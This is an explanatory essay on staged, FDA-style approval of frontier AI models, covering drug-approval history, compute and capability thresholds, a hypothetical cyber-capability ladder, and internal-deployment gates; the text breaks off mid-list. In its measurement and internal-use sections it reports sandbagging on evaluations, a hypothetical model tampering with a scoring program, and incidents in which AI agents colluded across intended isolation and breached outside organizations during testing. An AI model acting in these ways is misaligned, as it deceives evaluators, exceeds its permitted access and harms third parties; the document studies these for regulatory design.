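# Staged, FDA-style approval of frontier AI models

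## Drug approval and the proposal to apply it to AI

Staged approval is a proposed form of regulation that would require the developer of a frontier AI model to get official permission before training the model, again before letting a limited group of outsiders use it, and again before offering it to the public. Each point where the developer must wait for permission is called a gate. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the newest systems behind ChatGPT or Claude. Supporters usually explain the idea by comparing it to drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that decides which medicines may go on sale, and the proposal is commonly called "an FDA for AI".

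Much of the debate has compared AI regulation to drug approval loosely. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) complained of "vague metaphors", which they found understandable early in a public debate but not once people discuss actual policies. Whether the drug system is a good model depends on what the FDA does in practice, which differs in some ways from the popular picture.

### How a new drug reaches the US market

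A developer first tests a compound in the laboratory and in animals, largely to learn how toxic it is. Before giving it to people, the developer must file an investigational new drug application (IND). The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, lists what goes into one: the animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, plans for the proposed trials, and any earlier research in humans. A review team that includes a physician, a statistician and a pharmacologist then has 30 days to respond. It can let the trials begin or impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops them. It can impose a hold for reasons such as an unreasonable risk to volunteers or too little information about the risk in the application. Holds are rare. More often the agency comments on a trial's design, and developers can ignore its suggestions as long as the trial meets federal standards.

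Phase I puts the drug into humans for the first time. The legal definition, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 312.21 Phases of an investigation*, gives the usual number of participants as 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers. Researchers study how the body processes the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase II tests whether the drug works against a particular disease and identifies common short-term side effects, usually in no more than several hundred patients with that disease. Phase III enrolls several hundred to several thousand people and, by the FDA guide's estimate, lasts one to four years. It must produce enough evidence to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks and to write the label for physicians. Most of the safety data come from Phase III, because a side effect too uncommon to appear among a few hundred patients may appear among a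 few thousand.

The FDA makes two big decisions about a drug, whether the developer may start testing it on people and whether the developer may sell it. It supervises the trials continuously in between, but the developer doesn't need separate formal permission to move from one phase to the next. Under the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, one IND can cover several phases, and the phases may overlap. The developer tells the FDA about new trial plans and serious side effects as they arise, and the agency can impose a hold.

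Most candidate drugs never reach the decision on whether they can be sold. The FDA estimates that about 70 percent of drugs move on from Phase I, about 33 percent from Phase II and 25 to 30 percent from Phase III. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get through all three phases. The FDA does not have to refuse the rest, because a developer that sees poor results can end the trials itself.

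A developer with good results files a new drug application (NDA). According to a description archived by the California Courts, it contains all the animal and human data with their analyses, and information on how the drug behaves in the body and how the company makes it. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review. Its reviewers then assess the research and the proposed label, and inspectors visit the factories. The agency either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter", which withholds approval. It aims to act on at least 90 percent of applications for standard drugs within about ten months. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, the developer must show that the drug is safe and effective "for its intended use in the population studied". An approval therefore covers a stated purpose and a stated group of patients, which makes it difficult to approve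 a general-purpose AI model in the same way.

The FDA has kept the same approval stages but changed how much evidence it expects. From the 1960s its standard was two large controlled trials, and its guide for patients still mentions two. In February 2026 the agency's commissioner and one of his senior deputies announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one such trial plus confirming evidence would normally suffice. The confirming evidence can come from sources such as animal models, related drugs or ordinary medical practice. The agency had been legally able to accept a single trial since 1997, and BioPharma Dive noted that many recent drugs had already been approved on the basis of one.

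After a drug is approved and on sale, the FDA often requires follow-up studies, known as Phase IV, which enroll several thousand patients. It also collects reports of adverse events from companies. If this evidence is unfavorable, the FDA can demand new warnings on the label or take the drug off the market. Carpenter and Ezell observe that approval is therefore reversible in practice.

### Where the FDA's powers came from

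Congress built this system in pieces, mostly after people had died. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 regulated labels but let companies sell untested medicines. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Co. developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a widely used drug for strep infections. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that the company's laboratory checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance of "Elixir Sulfanilamide", but not whether it was poisonous, and that the company shipped 633 crates. The elixir contained diethylene glycol, which is used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people, many of them children, before FDA staff had retrieved what was left. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, but the FDA had only 60 days to refuse and no power to test whether the drug worked. Congress gave the agency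 more power after thalidomide, a treatment for morning sickness in pregnancy, caused severe birth defects, mainly outside the United States. The FDA had refused to approve thalidomide, and the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes how that refusal raised the agency's standing and helped justify wider powers. The 1962 amendments extended the deadline to 180 days and required clinical trials of both safety and effectiveness for approval.

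### What approval regulation is

Drug approval is a form of what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation. By their definition, a regulator requires a firm to test something before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. Both the mandatory testing and the power to veto are essential. Staged approval is approval regulation with a series of decisions, each permitting wider use than the last.

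Several familiar kinds of rule have one of these elements and lack the other, or have neither:

- Under a *registration* rule, a firm tells the authorities that it exists or that it has built a certain product. It need not test anything, and nobody rules on the product.
- Under a *disclosure* rule, the firm hands over information. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and which is no longer in force, required developers of certain large models to report test results to the government. The government's permission to release a model did not depend on the results.
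- In an *audit*, someone examines the firm's records, its conduct or the product itself. The findings may be damaging, but the firm can carry on unless some other rule prevents it.
- In a *conformity assessment*, someone checks a product against published standards before it goes on sale. The EU's AI Act uses this method for high-risk systems, and often the company does the checking itself.

Conformity assessment most resembles approval regulation, since a product that fails may not enter the market. Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless treat it as a different way of regulating entry. In approval regulation, an official decides based on experiments the regulator required and, for drugs, weighs benefit against harm. A conformity assessment checks only whether the product meets the standard.

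Salvador defines approval regulation more broadly. He argues that a regulator that can force a product off the market is a de facto approval regulator, because it in effect controls the release decision too. That seems too broad under Carpenter and Ezell's definition. A power of recall may make a company cautious, but it does not require the company to run particular experiments before release or to share the data with anyone.

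The proposal insists on both elements because each strengthens the other. Firms follow the FDA's rules on how to conduct a trial because they need the trial's results to win approval. Carpenter and Ezell add two further effects on behavior. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the firm would need to convince itself, so firms test more than they otherwise would. A drug company also earns more from new products than from old ones, so it will apply to the same agency again and has reason to keep a good reputation there. They also point out that the main cost of such a system comes from the experiments that precede the decision, and much less from the decision itself.

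Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, discussed the burden of proof in *An FDA for AI?*, a podcast interview with the journalist Justin Hendrix (Hendrix, 2023). The British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had just obtained a promise of early access to new models. Dunlop objected that the institute's staff would have to find the dangers, whereas a drug company has to demonstrate safety and the FDA can refuse approval if the evidence falls short. Early access of this kind lets officials test a model but does not let them block its release.

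### The proposal for AI

The idea predates the current generation of chatbots. In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that opaque algorithms resemble complex drugs and that dangerous ones could produce crises like those in the FDA's history, which he wanted to learn from and avoid repeating. Two years later, Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell called in *Wired* for drug-style trials of algorithms. They wanted the level of scrutiny to vary, as the FDA's does between medicines and nutritional supplements. Both proposals concerned algorithms of all sorts.

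In 2023 the focus moved to the largest models. At a Senate hearing that May, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and a prominent critic of the AI industry, proposed an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would evaluate large-scale deployment and balance risks against benefits. At the same hearing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. "Frontier AI Regulation", a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, suggested requiring a government license to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. It cited a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of respondents supported an FDA-like regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. In September the senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would require developers to hold licenses,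 with testing before deployment among the conditions. Opponents organized just as quickly, and Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called the approach a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation".

The Ada Lovelace Institute's "Safe before sale", which Dunlop wrote with Merlin Stein of the University of Oxford, appeared in December 2023 and was among the first attempts to work out the comparison for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build their products. Speaking to Hendrix, Stein named five features of the FDA's approach that they thought worth copying:

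- oversight that grows stricter with the risk and novelty of the product;
- continuous contact between developer and regulator;
- wide access to the developer's information;
- a burden of proof that rests on the developer;
- an attempt to balance innovation against safety and effectiveness.

He compared clinical trials to "sandboxes", controlled settings in which officials can study a model closely before release. Hendrix raised the usual objection that compliance costs harm innovation. Stein conceded that cost matters and added that the FDA's method works mainly for risks that a clinical trial can reveal. He also said that the FDA took a century to reach its present form and that AI regulators, who do not have a century, should start building now.

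The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, was more skeptical in August 2024. It took no position on whether the United States needs a new agency and called "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It thought FDA-style approval fits best where a company applies AI to a specific task, such as medical diagnosis, because an evaluator can then check whether the product does what its maker claims. Nobody can list all the uses of a foundation model in advance, so the institute thought financial regulation, which addresses risks across a whole system, might be a better guide for those models. It also objected that proposals focus on safety and rarely address effectiveness, which is true of nearly every proposal for frontier models. The FDA can approve a toxic cancer drug because it has evidence of benefit to weigh against the harm.

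Salvador's *Certified Safe*, from the same year, is the most detailed of these proposals. It lays out a complete procedure for a hypothetical federal agency, from the first plans for a model to its supervision after release. The procedure is modeled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft, with some principles taken from the FDA.

The introduction to the AI Now Institute report, written in July 2024, described mandatory checks before release as "a distant prospect". Less than two years later, on May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said that officials were studying an executive order to put new models through a process so that they would reach the public only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)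 tied the plan to fears that models like Anthropic's Mythos could endanger business and government networks. The process Hassett described was narrower than drug approval, since he spoke of models that create security vulnerabilities and did not mention effectiveness.

### The stages side by side

The table matches the stages of drug approval with their closest counterparts in the proposals for AI. The right-hand column gives the corresponding step in Salvador's procedure, the most fully specified of these proposals.

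| Drug stage | Proposed AI counterpart | Step in Salvador's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Early design and consultation with the regulator | The developer reports how much computation it plans to use. Projects above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations enter the process. |
| Investigational new drug application | Approval of the training plan | The developer submits the model's design, a training timeline, predicted capabilities, safety measures and site security. The agency issues a Training Authorization. |
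| Phase I | Testing inside the developer, during and after training | The developer compares the model's abilities with the predictions at regular checkpoints, then runs the experiments in an agreed certification plan. The agency repeats a sample of them. |
| Phases II and III | Limited release to a restricted set of outside users, under monitoring | No separate stage, though the agency can restrict where and how the developer deploys the model. |
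| New drug application and approval | Approval for general deployment | The agency checks the results against a list of requirements, the Certification Basis. It then issues a Model Deployment Card, which states the permitted uses, and instructions for continued safety. |
| Phase IV and monitoring | Follow-up studies and incident reports | The developer repeats capability tests and reports incidents. The agency inspects, and can suspend or revoke the certificate. |

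The match is loosest in the second row. When a company files an IND, the drug already exists and the company is asking to give it to people. An AI developer submitting a training plan would be asking to make the product. Carpenter and Ezell explain why a regulator might require approval that early: a drug that never reaches the market endangers hardly anyone, but a thief who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, has the working model. Salvador gives the same reason for his Training Authorization.

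The proposals also differ in how many approvals they require. Marcus spoke of evaluating large-scale deployment and Hassett of proof before release, each of which amounts to a single approval. Anderljung and colleagues would require one for deployment and perhaps another for development. Salvador proposes four, one at the end of each phase before deployment, although he allows that a first version might start with approval before release and add approval before training once models become more attractive to thieves. Stein and Dunlop told Hendrix they wanted oversight across the whole life of a foundation model, and further approvals from the regulators of particular industries for products built on it.

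## Which models need approval and how requirements rise with capability

Most AI models aren't dangerous enough to justify making developers wait for approval. A staged approval system therefore needs an entry test, a rule that decides which models need approval. Later stages can't catch a dangerous model that the entry test misses, because the model never reaches them.

The word "frontier" is too loosely defined to establish which models need approval. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects several competing definitions. Some compare a model with the most advanced ones of its day, others depend on whether it could have dangerous abilities, and governments have used the amount of computation that went into training. On November 10, 2026, the Australian government announced mandatory protections for frontier AI, which it described as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting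 edge of current technological capability". The announcement gave no thresholds, as the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out, so a company can't tell from that description whether it needs permission.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes both numbers as proxies for capability.

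Developers can estimate the figure in advance. For the usual kind of language model, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 10²⁶ FLOP. Both numbers would appear in a training plan, so a regulator can apply the test before the model exists. Nobody can measure the abilities of a model that no one has trained yet.

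The weakness of a compute threshold is that the abilities it corresponds to change over time. According to *Certified Safe*, training compute had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017, and algorithms had improved at a similar pace. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. An ability that once required 10²⁶ FLOP would then require 10²⁵ after a little over two years, and a model with that ability could avoid approval under a threshold fixed at 10²⁶. Larger training budgets also push more models over the threshold, including some that officials no longer find worrying, although no model had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP as of 2024.

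The count also leaves out computation that a model uses after training. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* attributes part of the recent progress to models that use more computation while answering. A large training run can also produce a harmless model, for instance because the developer used inefficient methods. *Certified Safe* lists the possible failure to filter out safe models as one of five major challenges for approval regulation and recommends research into better filters.

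### The size of the developer

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, adds the developer's finances to the test. The rules would apply to a model if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP and its developer either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. The newspaper expected the rules to cover a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Anthropic has since turned the framework into a draft federal bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarizes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

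The financial conditions spare universities and small companies the cost of compliance and keep the number of firms small enough for an agency to watch. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may depend on an industry with few firms, because a regulator has to know who is developing products and whether they are running the required tests.

The argument against financial thresholds is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Drug regulation attaches to "the molecule even more than the firm", in Carpenter and Ezell's words, so a small biotechnology company needs approval just as Pfizer does. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models in 2024 at over $100 million. A developer with little revenue could spend several times that much on a training run and still fall below both of Anthropic's financial thresholds. *Certified Safe* also expected a single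 run to cost $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued, so this gap matters less for the largest models than for developers who reach the same abilities a year or two later for less money.

Limiting review by developer nationality can create a similar gap. Politico's sources said the vetting the White House began arranging in 2026 would cover only top-tier products from US developers and exempt lower-cost software, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. A foreign model that Americans can download would therefore escape review, no matter how capable it was.

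### Measured capability

The most direct way to decide which models need approval is to measure what they can do. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has written a sample policy that lets developers still behind the frontier rely on light "pre-frontier" measures as long as their model passes two inexpensive checks. The model's general ability must be below that of the leading models of a chosen date, such as early 2024. The model must also score well below those models and human experts on tests of hazardous abilities. The second check can catch a model that is mediocre overall but strong in, say, virology.

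If "frontier" is defined by comparison with today's best models, a dangerous model stops qualifying once several better ones appear, even though it is just as dangerous as before. Choosing a fixed date avoids this problem, but a fixed standard will eventually cover ordinary products. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a US standards body that would define and regularly update the benchmarks for identifying frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*. Regular updates would help with both problems, provided the body raises a threshold because society is better protected and not merely because the industry has advanced.

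OpenAI proposed a different measure on November 30, 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the company considers "perplexity", used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for capability thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probability pᵢ to the i-th token of a text with n tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ).

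A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Measuring it takes little compute and, unlike an exam, has no obvious ceiling. But perplexity measures prediction in general, so a regulator can't use it to tell whether a model can break into a network. Results from two models are comparable only if the test uses the same text and adjusts for how each model divides text into tokens.

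Any test of ability can also fail to identify a capable model because the testers used it badly or because the model deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging.

| Entry test | Usable before training? | What it lets through | What it catches needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Efficiently trained models, and models that gain ability from extra computation while answering | Large but weak models, and more ordinary models each year |
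| Developer size, combined with compute | Yes | Dangerous models from small developers | Harmless large models from rich companies |
| Measured capability | No | Models that testers used badly, and models that sandbag | Harmless models that do well on a crude test |

These weaknesses suggest using compute and capability at different stages. A compute threshold could bring a project into the system at the training-plan stage, and cheap capability tests could then exempt the finished model from later gates if it proved weak. The same tests could bring in a smaller model that proved unexpectedly strong. Company size seems better suited to deciding who pays for the tests than which models need them.

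### What an approval covers

An entry test depends on officials being able to tell one model from another. Carpenter and Ezell call this the identifiability of the regulated unit, the thing being approved, and list it first among the conditions that make drug approval possible. For drugs, the unit is usually a molecule, but Carpenter and Ezell add that the law partly creates the unit through categories such as "investigational new drug". Legislators could create a category for AI models too, but they would have to decide how much a model may change before it counts as a different one.

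Developers and users routinely change models after training. One way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of data. This can add a skill or remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a law treated a modified model as new only if the modification used at least a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, anyone could use just under 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it without a new review, and removing the refusals would take a tiny fraction of that.

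Distillation can produce a capable model that falls below the compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model can acquire much of the larger model's ability with far less computation. A regulator could add the larger model's compute to the total, but this would also catch every small model that had learned only a simple task from a large one, such as summarizing emails. Testing the small model directly makes more sense.

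A developer can change what a model can do without altering the model, by giving it tools such as a web browser or a program for running code. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes agents (models that carry out tasks through such tools) and groups of cooperating agents in its definition of frontier AI, and treats the frontier's boundary as dependent on tools, permissions and operating environments. Approval of the model alone would therefore cover only part of what a user receives.

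A workable approval would cover one version of the model together with the tools, permissions, computing budget, safeguards and group of users named in the application. The developer would need fresh evidence for any change that could increase the model's dangerous abilities or weaken its safeguards. OpenAI already follows a similar rule voluntarily for its own model reports. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must revise its report on a model if later training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. For its most capable models, it also reviews whether the report needs an update at least every six months.

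Developers often change the models they host, and a full review of every change under this definition would stop them from fixing faults quickly. A short standard set of tests could identify the changes that need more attention. Models with downloadable weights need stricter treatment, because their developer can't supervise what others do to them. A regulator should assume that someone will modify these models so that they no longer refuse harmful requests, and should test a copy modified in this way.

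Old test results remain useful after a model changes, but some are a better guide to the new version than others. If one version could write a working computer virus, officials can reasonably assume that its successor can too, until somebody shows otherwise. They can conclude much less from an earlier version's failure, because the successor may have better training, better tools or more time to work. Safeguards call for the same caution, because refusals that held in one version may fail after fine-tuning.

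### How requirements rise with capability

Once a model is subject to approval, its developer's obligations can depend on the model's capabilities. They are usually tied to capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines a capability threshold as a level at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. METR found such thresholds when it compared twelve companies' policies.

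OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels: "High", which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", which could open unprecedented new ones. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at Critical also needs them during development, because a theft or an accident inside the company could itself cause severe harm. In a staged system, the Critical level would therefore affect internal use, before any outsider has access.

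OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose these by asking whether a risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The list of hazards depends partly on who asks for it and why. In 2025, OpenAI handled persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it matched to European and Californian rules, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

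Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological risk separate known weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 system card, the safety report for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true, since help with known weapons does not amount to help with new ones, but the CB-2 verdict depends heavily on Anthropic's judgment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gives Anthropic the highest overall grade but urges it to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

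Companies can also rewrite their own rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its model Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The revision may well have improved the rules, and OpenAI accepted new monitoring that used about 20 percent extra computing power. Still, a company should not be able to change an official threshold while its own model is approaching it.

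*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have the government define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would do this jointly. The proposal borrows from the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and from the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. The AI levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would check them against real incidents and publish them within six months. The proposal leaves the hard part, defining the levels, to the agencies. Biosafety levels work because experts know a good deal about how each pathogen spreads and kills, but they have much less experience with AI models.

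A common scale with quantitative tiers could also help people compare a model's risks with its benefits, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025). The Initiative argues that mitigations should correspond to each risk tier. It also observes that society bears the combined risk from all companies, while most discussion examines companies one at a time.

### A ladder for cyber capability

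A hypothetical scale for cyber capability shows what such levels might contain. Suppose a regulator keeps three secret sets of tests:

- 100 exercises in exploiting known software flaws, each about a day's work for a professional;
- 50 attempts to break into a simulated company network and reach a marked file, with ordinary hacking tools and no human help;
- a group of up-to-date, well-protected systems with no publicly known flaws.

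A model goes to the highest level whose trigger it meets. The percentages are illustrative, and a regulator would have to justify them with evidence about what attackers can do.

| Level | Test result that triggers it | Safeguards required | Widest release permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None of the results below | Terms of use and incident reports | General deployment, including downloadable weights |
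| 2 | Solves at least 50% of the exercises | Refusals and monitoring for abuse | General deployment on the developer's servers; downloadable weights only if a copy without refusals passes a separate review |
| 3 | Completes at least 20% of the break-ins | Classifiers that block attacks, identity checks for advanced cyber work, strong protection against theft of the weights | General deployment with advanced cyber functions blocked; limited release of those functions to vetted defenders |
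| 4 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in at least two well-protected systems without human guidance | Isolation and constant monitoring from the first internal test, and protection of the weights against foreign governments | Internal use, then limited release to vetted defenders if outside experts fail to defeat the safeguards |

Levels 3 and 4 roughly follow OpenAI's High and Critical levels. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. According to Blockport, the company's Frontier Governance Framework puts a similar ability in Tier 3 of its cyber scale, so two documents from one company may use different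 labels.

The last column responds to the objection in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that existing thresholds set what developers must do but hardly address who may obtain the capability. People will disagree most about this column. OpenAI's framework allows a Critical model to be released if the safeguards are strong enough, whereas the ladder above would keep it from the public. Someone who trusts the safeguards could reasonably permit a public version with its cyber functions blocked. But users who got around the block would have a Level 4 model, so the decision would depend almost entirely on evidence about the safeguards. How testers gather that evidence is a question for the release gate.

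### When the measurements are unclear

A model might solve 60 of the 100 exercises, complete 7 of the 50 break-ins and find no unknown flaws. Its success rate on the break-ins is 14 percent, below the 20 percent trigger, so it appears to belong at Level 2. But with only 50 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval (calculated by Wilson's method) runs from about 7 to 26 percent, so the true rate could easily be above 20 percent.

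Running more tests can reduce this kind of uncertainty, but it doesn't solve other problems. One is saturation, which happens when models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark can no longer distinguish them. *Certified Safe* traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing earns 25 percent. GPT-2-XL, a model from before 2020, scored 32.4 percent. By 2024, Google's Gemini Ultra had reached 90 percent, about the same as human experts' 89.8 percent. On the cyber ladder, a model that solves 99 of the 100 exercises has clearly passed the trigger for Level 2, but its score is little help in deciding between Levels 3 and 4.

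METR's best-known measure has a ceiling too. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR gives models tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The estimate needs enough tasks on both sides of h, and long tasks are scarce. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), METR stated that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a law required extra safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, nobody could use that measure to establish whether a model had reached it.

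Scores also depend on how the testers treat cheating. Suppose that in 5 of the 43 failed break-ins the model had obtained the marked file by tampering with the scoring program. If testers count those attempts as failures, the success rate stays at 14 percent. If they leave them out, it becomes 7 out of 45, or about 16 percent. If they count them as successes, it becomes 12 out of 50, or 24 percent, and the model moves up to Level 3. For most tests it makes sense to treat cheating as failure, because the model did not do the task. But in a test of hacking, tampering with the scoring program is a sign of the ability being tested. The rules should therefore set the scoring method in advance and require developers to report cheating separately.

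One proposed remedy is a safety margin, which means applying the stricter requirements before a model reaches the dangerous level. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies mitigations before a model reaches one of its own "critical capability levels". The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) added a further set of levels, called tracked capability levels, in some domains. A sample policy from METR (2025) also uses margins, with their size depending on how uncertain the measurements are. METR wrote the sample largely around the EU's code of practice, and in its revision METR (2025) warns that it does not consider the policy state of the art or sufficient to reduce risks to an acceptable level.

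A margin must also allow for progress between tests. If a developer tested every six months and the relevant ability doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. To catch models before they could do eight-hour attacks, the regulator would have to set the trigger just below three hours. Many models still far from posing that danger would then have to meet the stricter requirements.

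Regulators could also combine several indicators, such as automated tests, attempts by human experts and reports of real incidents, and move a model up if any one of them crosses its threshold. If three independent tests each missed a dangerous ability 20 percent of the time, all three would miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. But if each also raised a false alarm for 10 percent of harmless models, at least one would do so for 27 percent of them. Real tests are not independent. A model that sandbags may do so in all of them, so the true chance of a miss is likely to be higher than 0.8 percent.

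The remaining remedy is to assign a model with an unclear result to the higher level. The model with 7 successes in 50 attempts would go to Level 3, because its confidence interval extends past 20 percent. Its developer could pay for a larger test. With 28 successes in 200 attempts, the success rate would still be 14 percent, but the upper end of the interval would fall to 19.5 percent and the model would qualify for Level 2. The regulator would have to fix the number of attempts beforehand. Otherwise, the developer could keep testing until it got a lucky result.

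This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug approval does, and gives companies a reason to improve the tests. But it works badly once models reach a test's ceiling. Every new frontier model would then go to Level 4, however much the models differed in danger, and would stay there until someone built a test hard enough to tell them apart.

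## Approving the training plan and internal use

Some proposals require the first approval before training, when the developer has only a plan, because harm can occur before the public gets access to the model. Thieves can copy the weights as soon as they exist. The developer can also use the model internally, often with fewer safeguards than customers would get, and the model can do damage from there.

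### Harm before release

A model can be more dangerous inside its developer's systems than when sold to customers. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request. An internal model may also have permissions on the company's servers that a customer's chatbot lacks, such as reading private code, starting training runs and calling on other models.

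Requiring approval only before release would not cover a model that its developer never releases. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies may cut back what they offer the public to gain a competitive advantage. A model that speeds up AI research could be worth more to its developer as a private tool than as a product.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents compromised parts of both Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*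 (2026) attributes most of the incident to a research model that the company used only internally and was running with reduced safeguards. A rule that applied only to released models would not have covered it. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

The behavior behind the attack emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs of it and failed to act on others. An inspector who saw test results during training might have caught the problem in May or June. The outside investigation can't settle this, because three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and, according to Fortune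 (2026), the company asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior, which could take weeks or months to establish.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, in which Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests". Malicious code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

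The OpenAI and Anthropic models did this damage while their developers were testing them. A gate for internal use therefore has to cover tests as well as employees' everyday work.

### Salvador's Training Authorization

*Certified Safe* describes how an agency might approve a training run. Once a developer reports a project above the compute threshold, the agency would normally appoint a board of senior inspectors, officials and independent machine-learning experts. The board would decide how closely to follow the project, based on the developer's experience, the novelty of the design and the planned release date. The same board would rule at each later approval stage, up to the decision on release.

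The developer then submits a Training Authorization Application, which contains:

- the model's architecture, its training data and the setting in which the developer plans to deploy it, with trade secrets marked;
- a timeline that gives the number of operations for each stage, from pretraining (learning from a huge body of text) through fine-tuning to reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results);
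- predicted test scores at several points during training, with a tolerance range around each and the data and arguments behind them;
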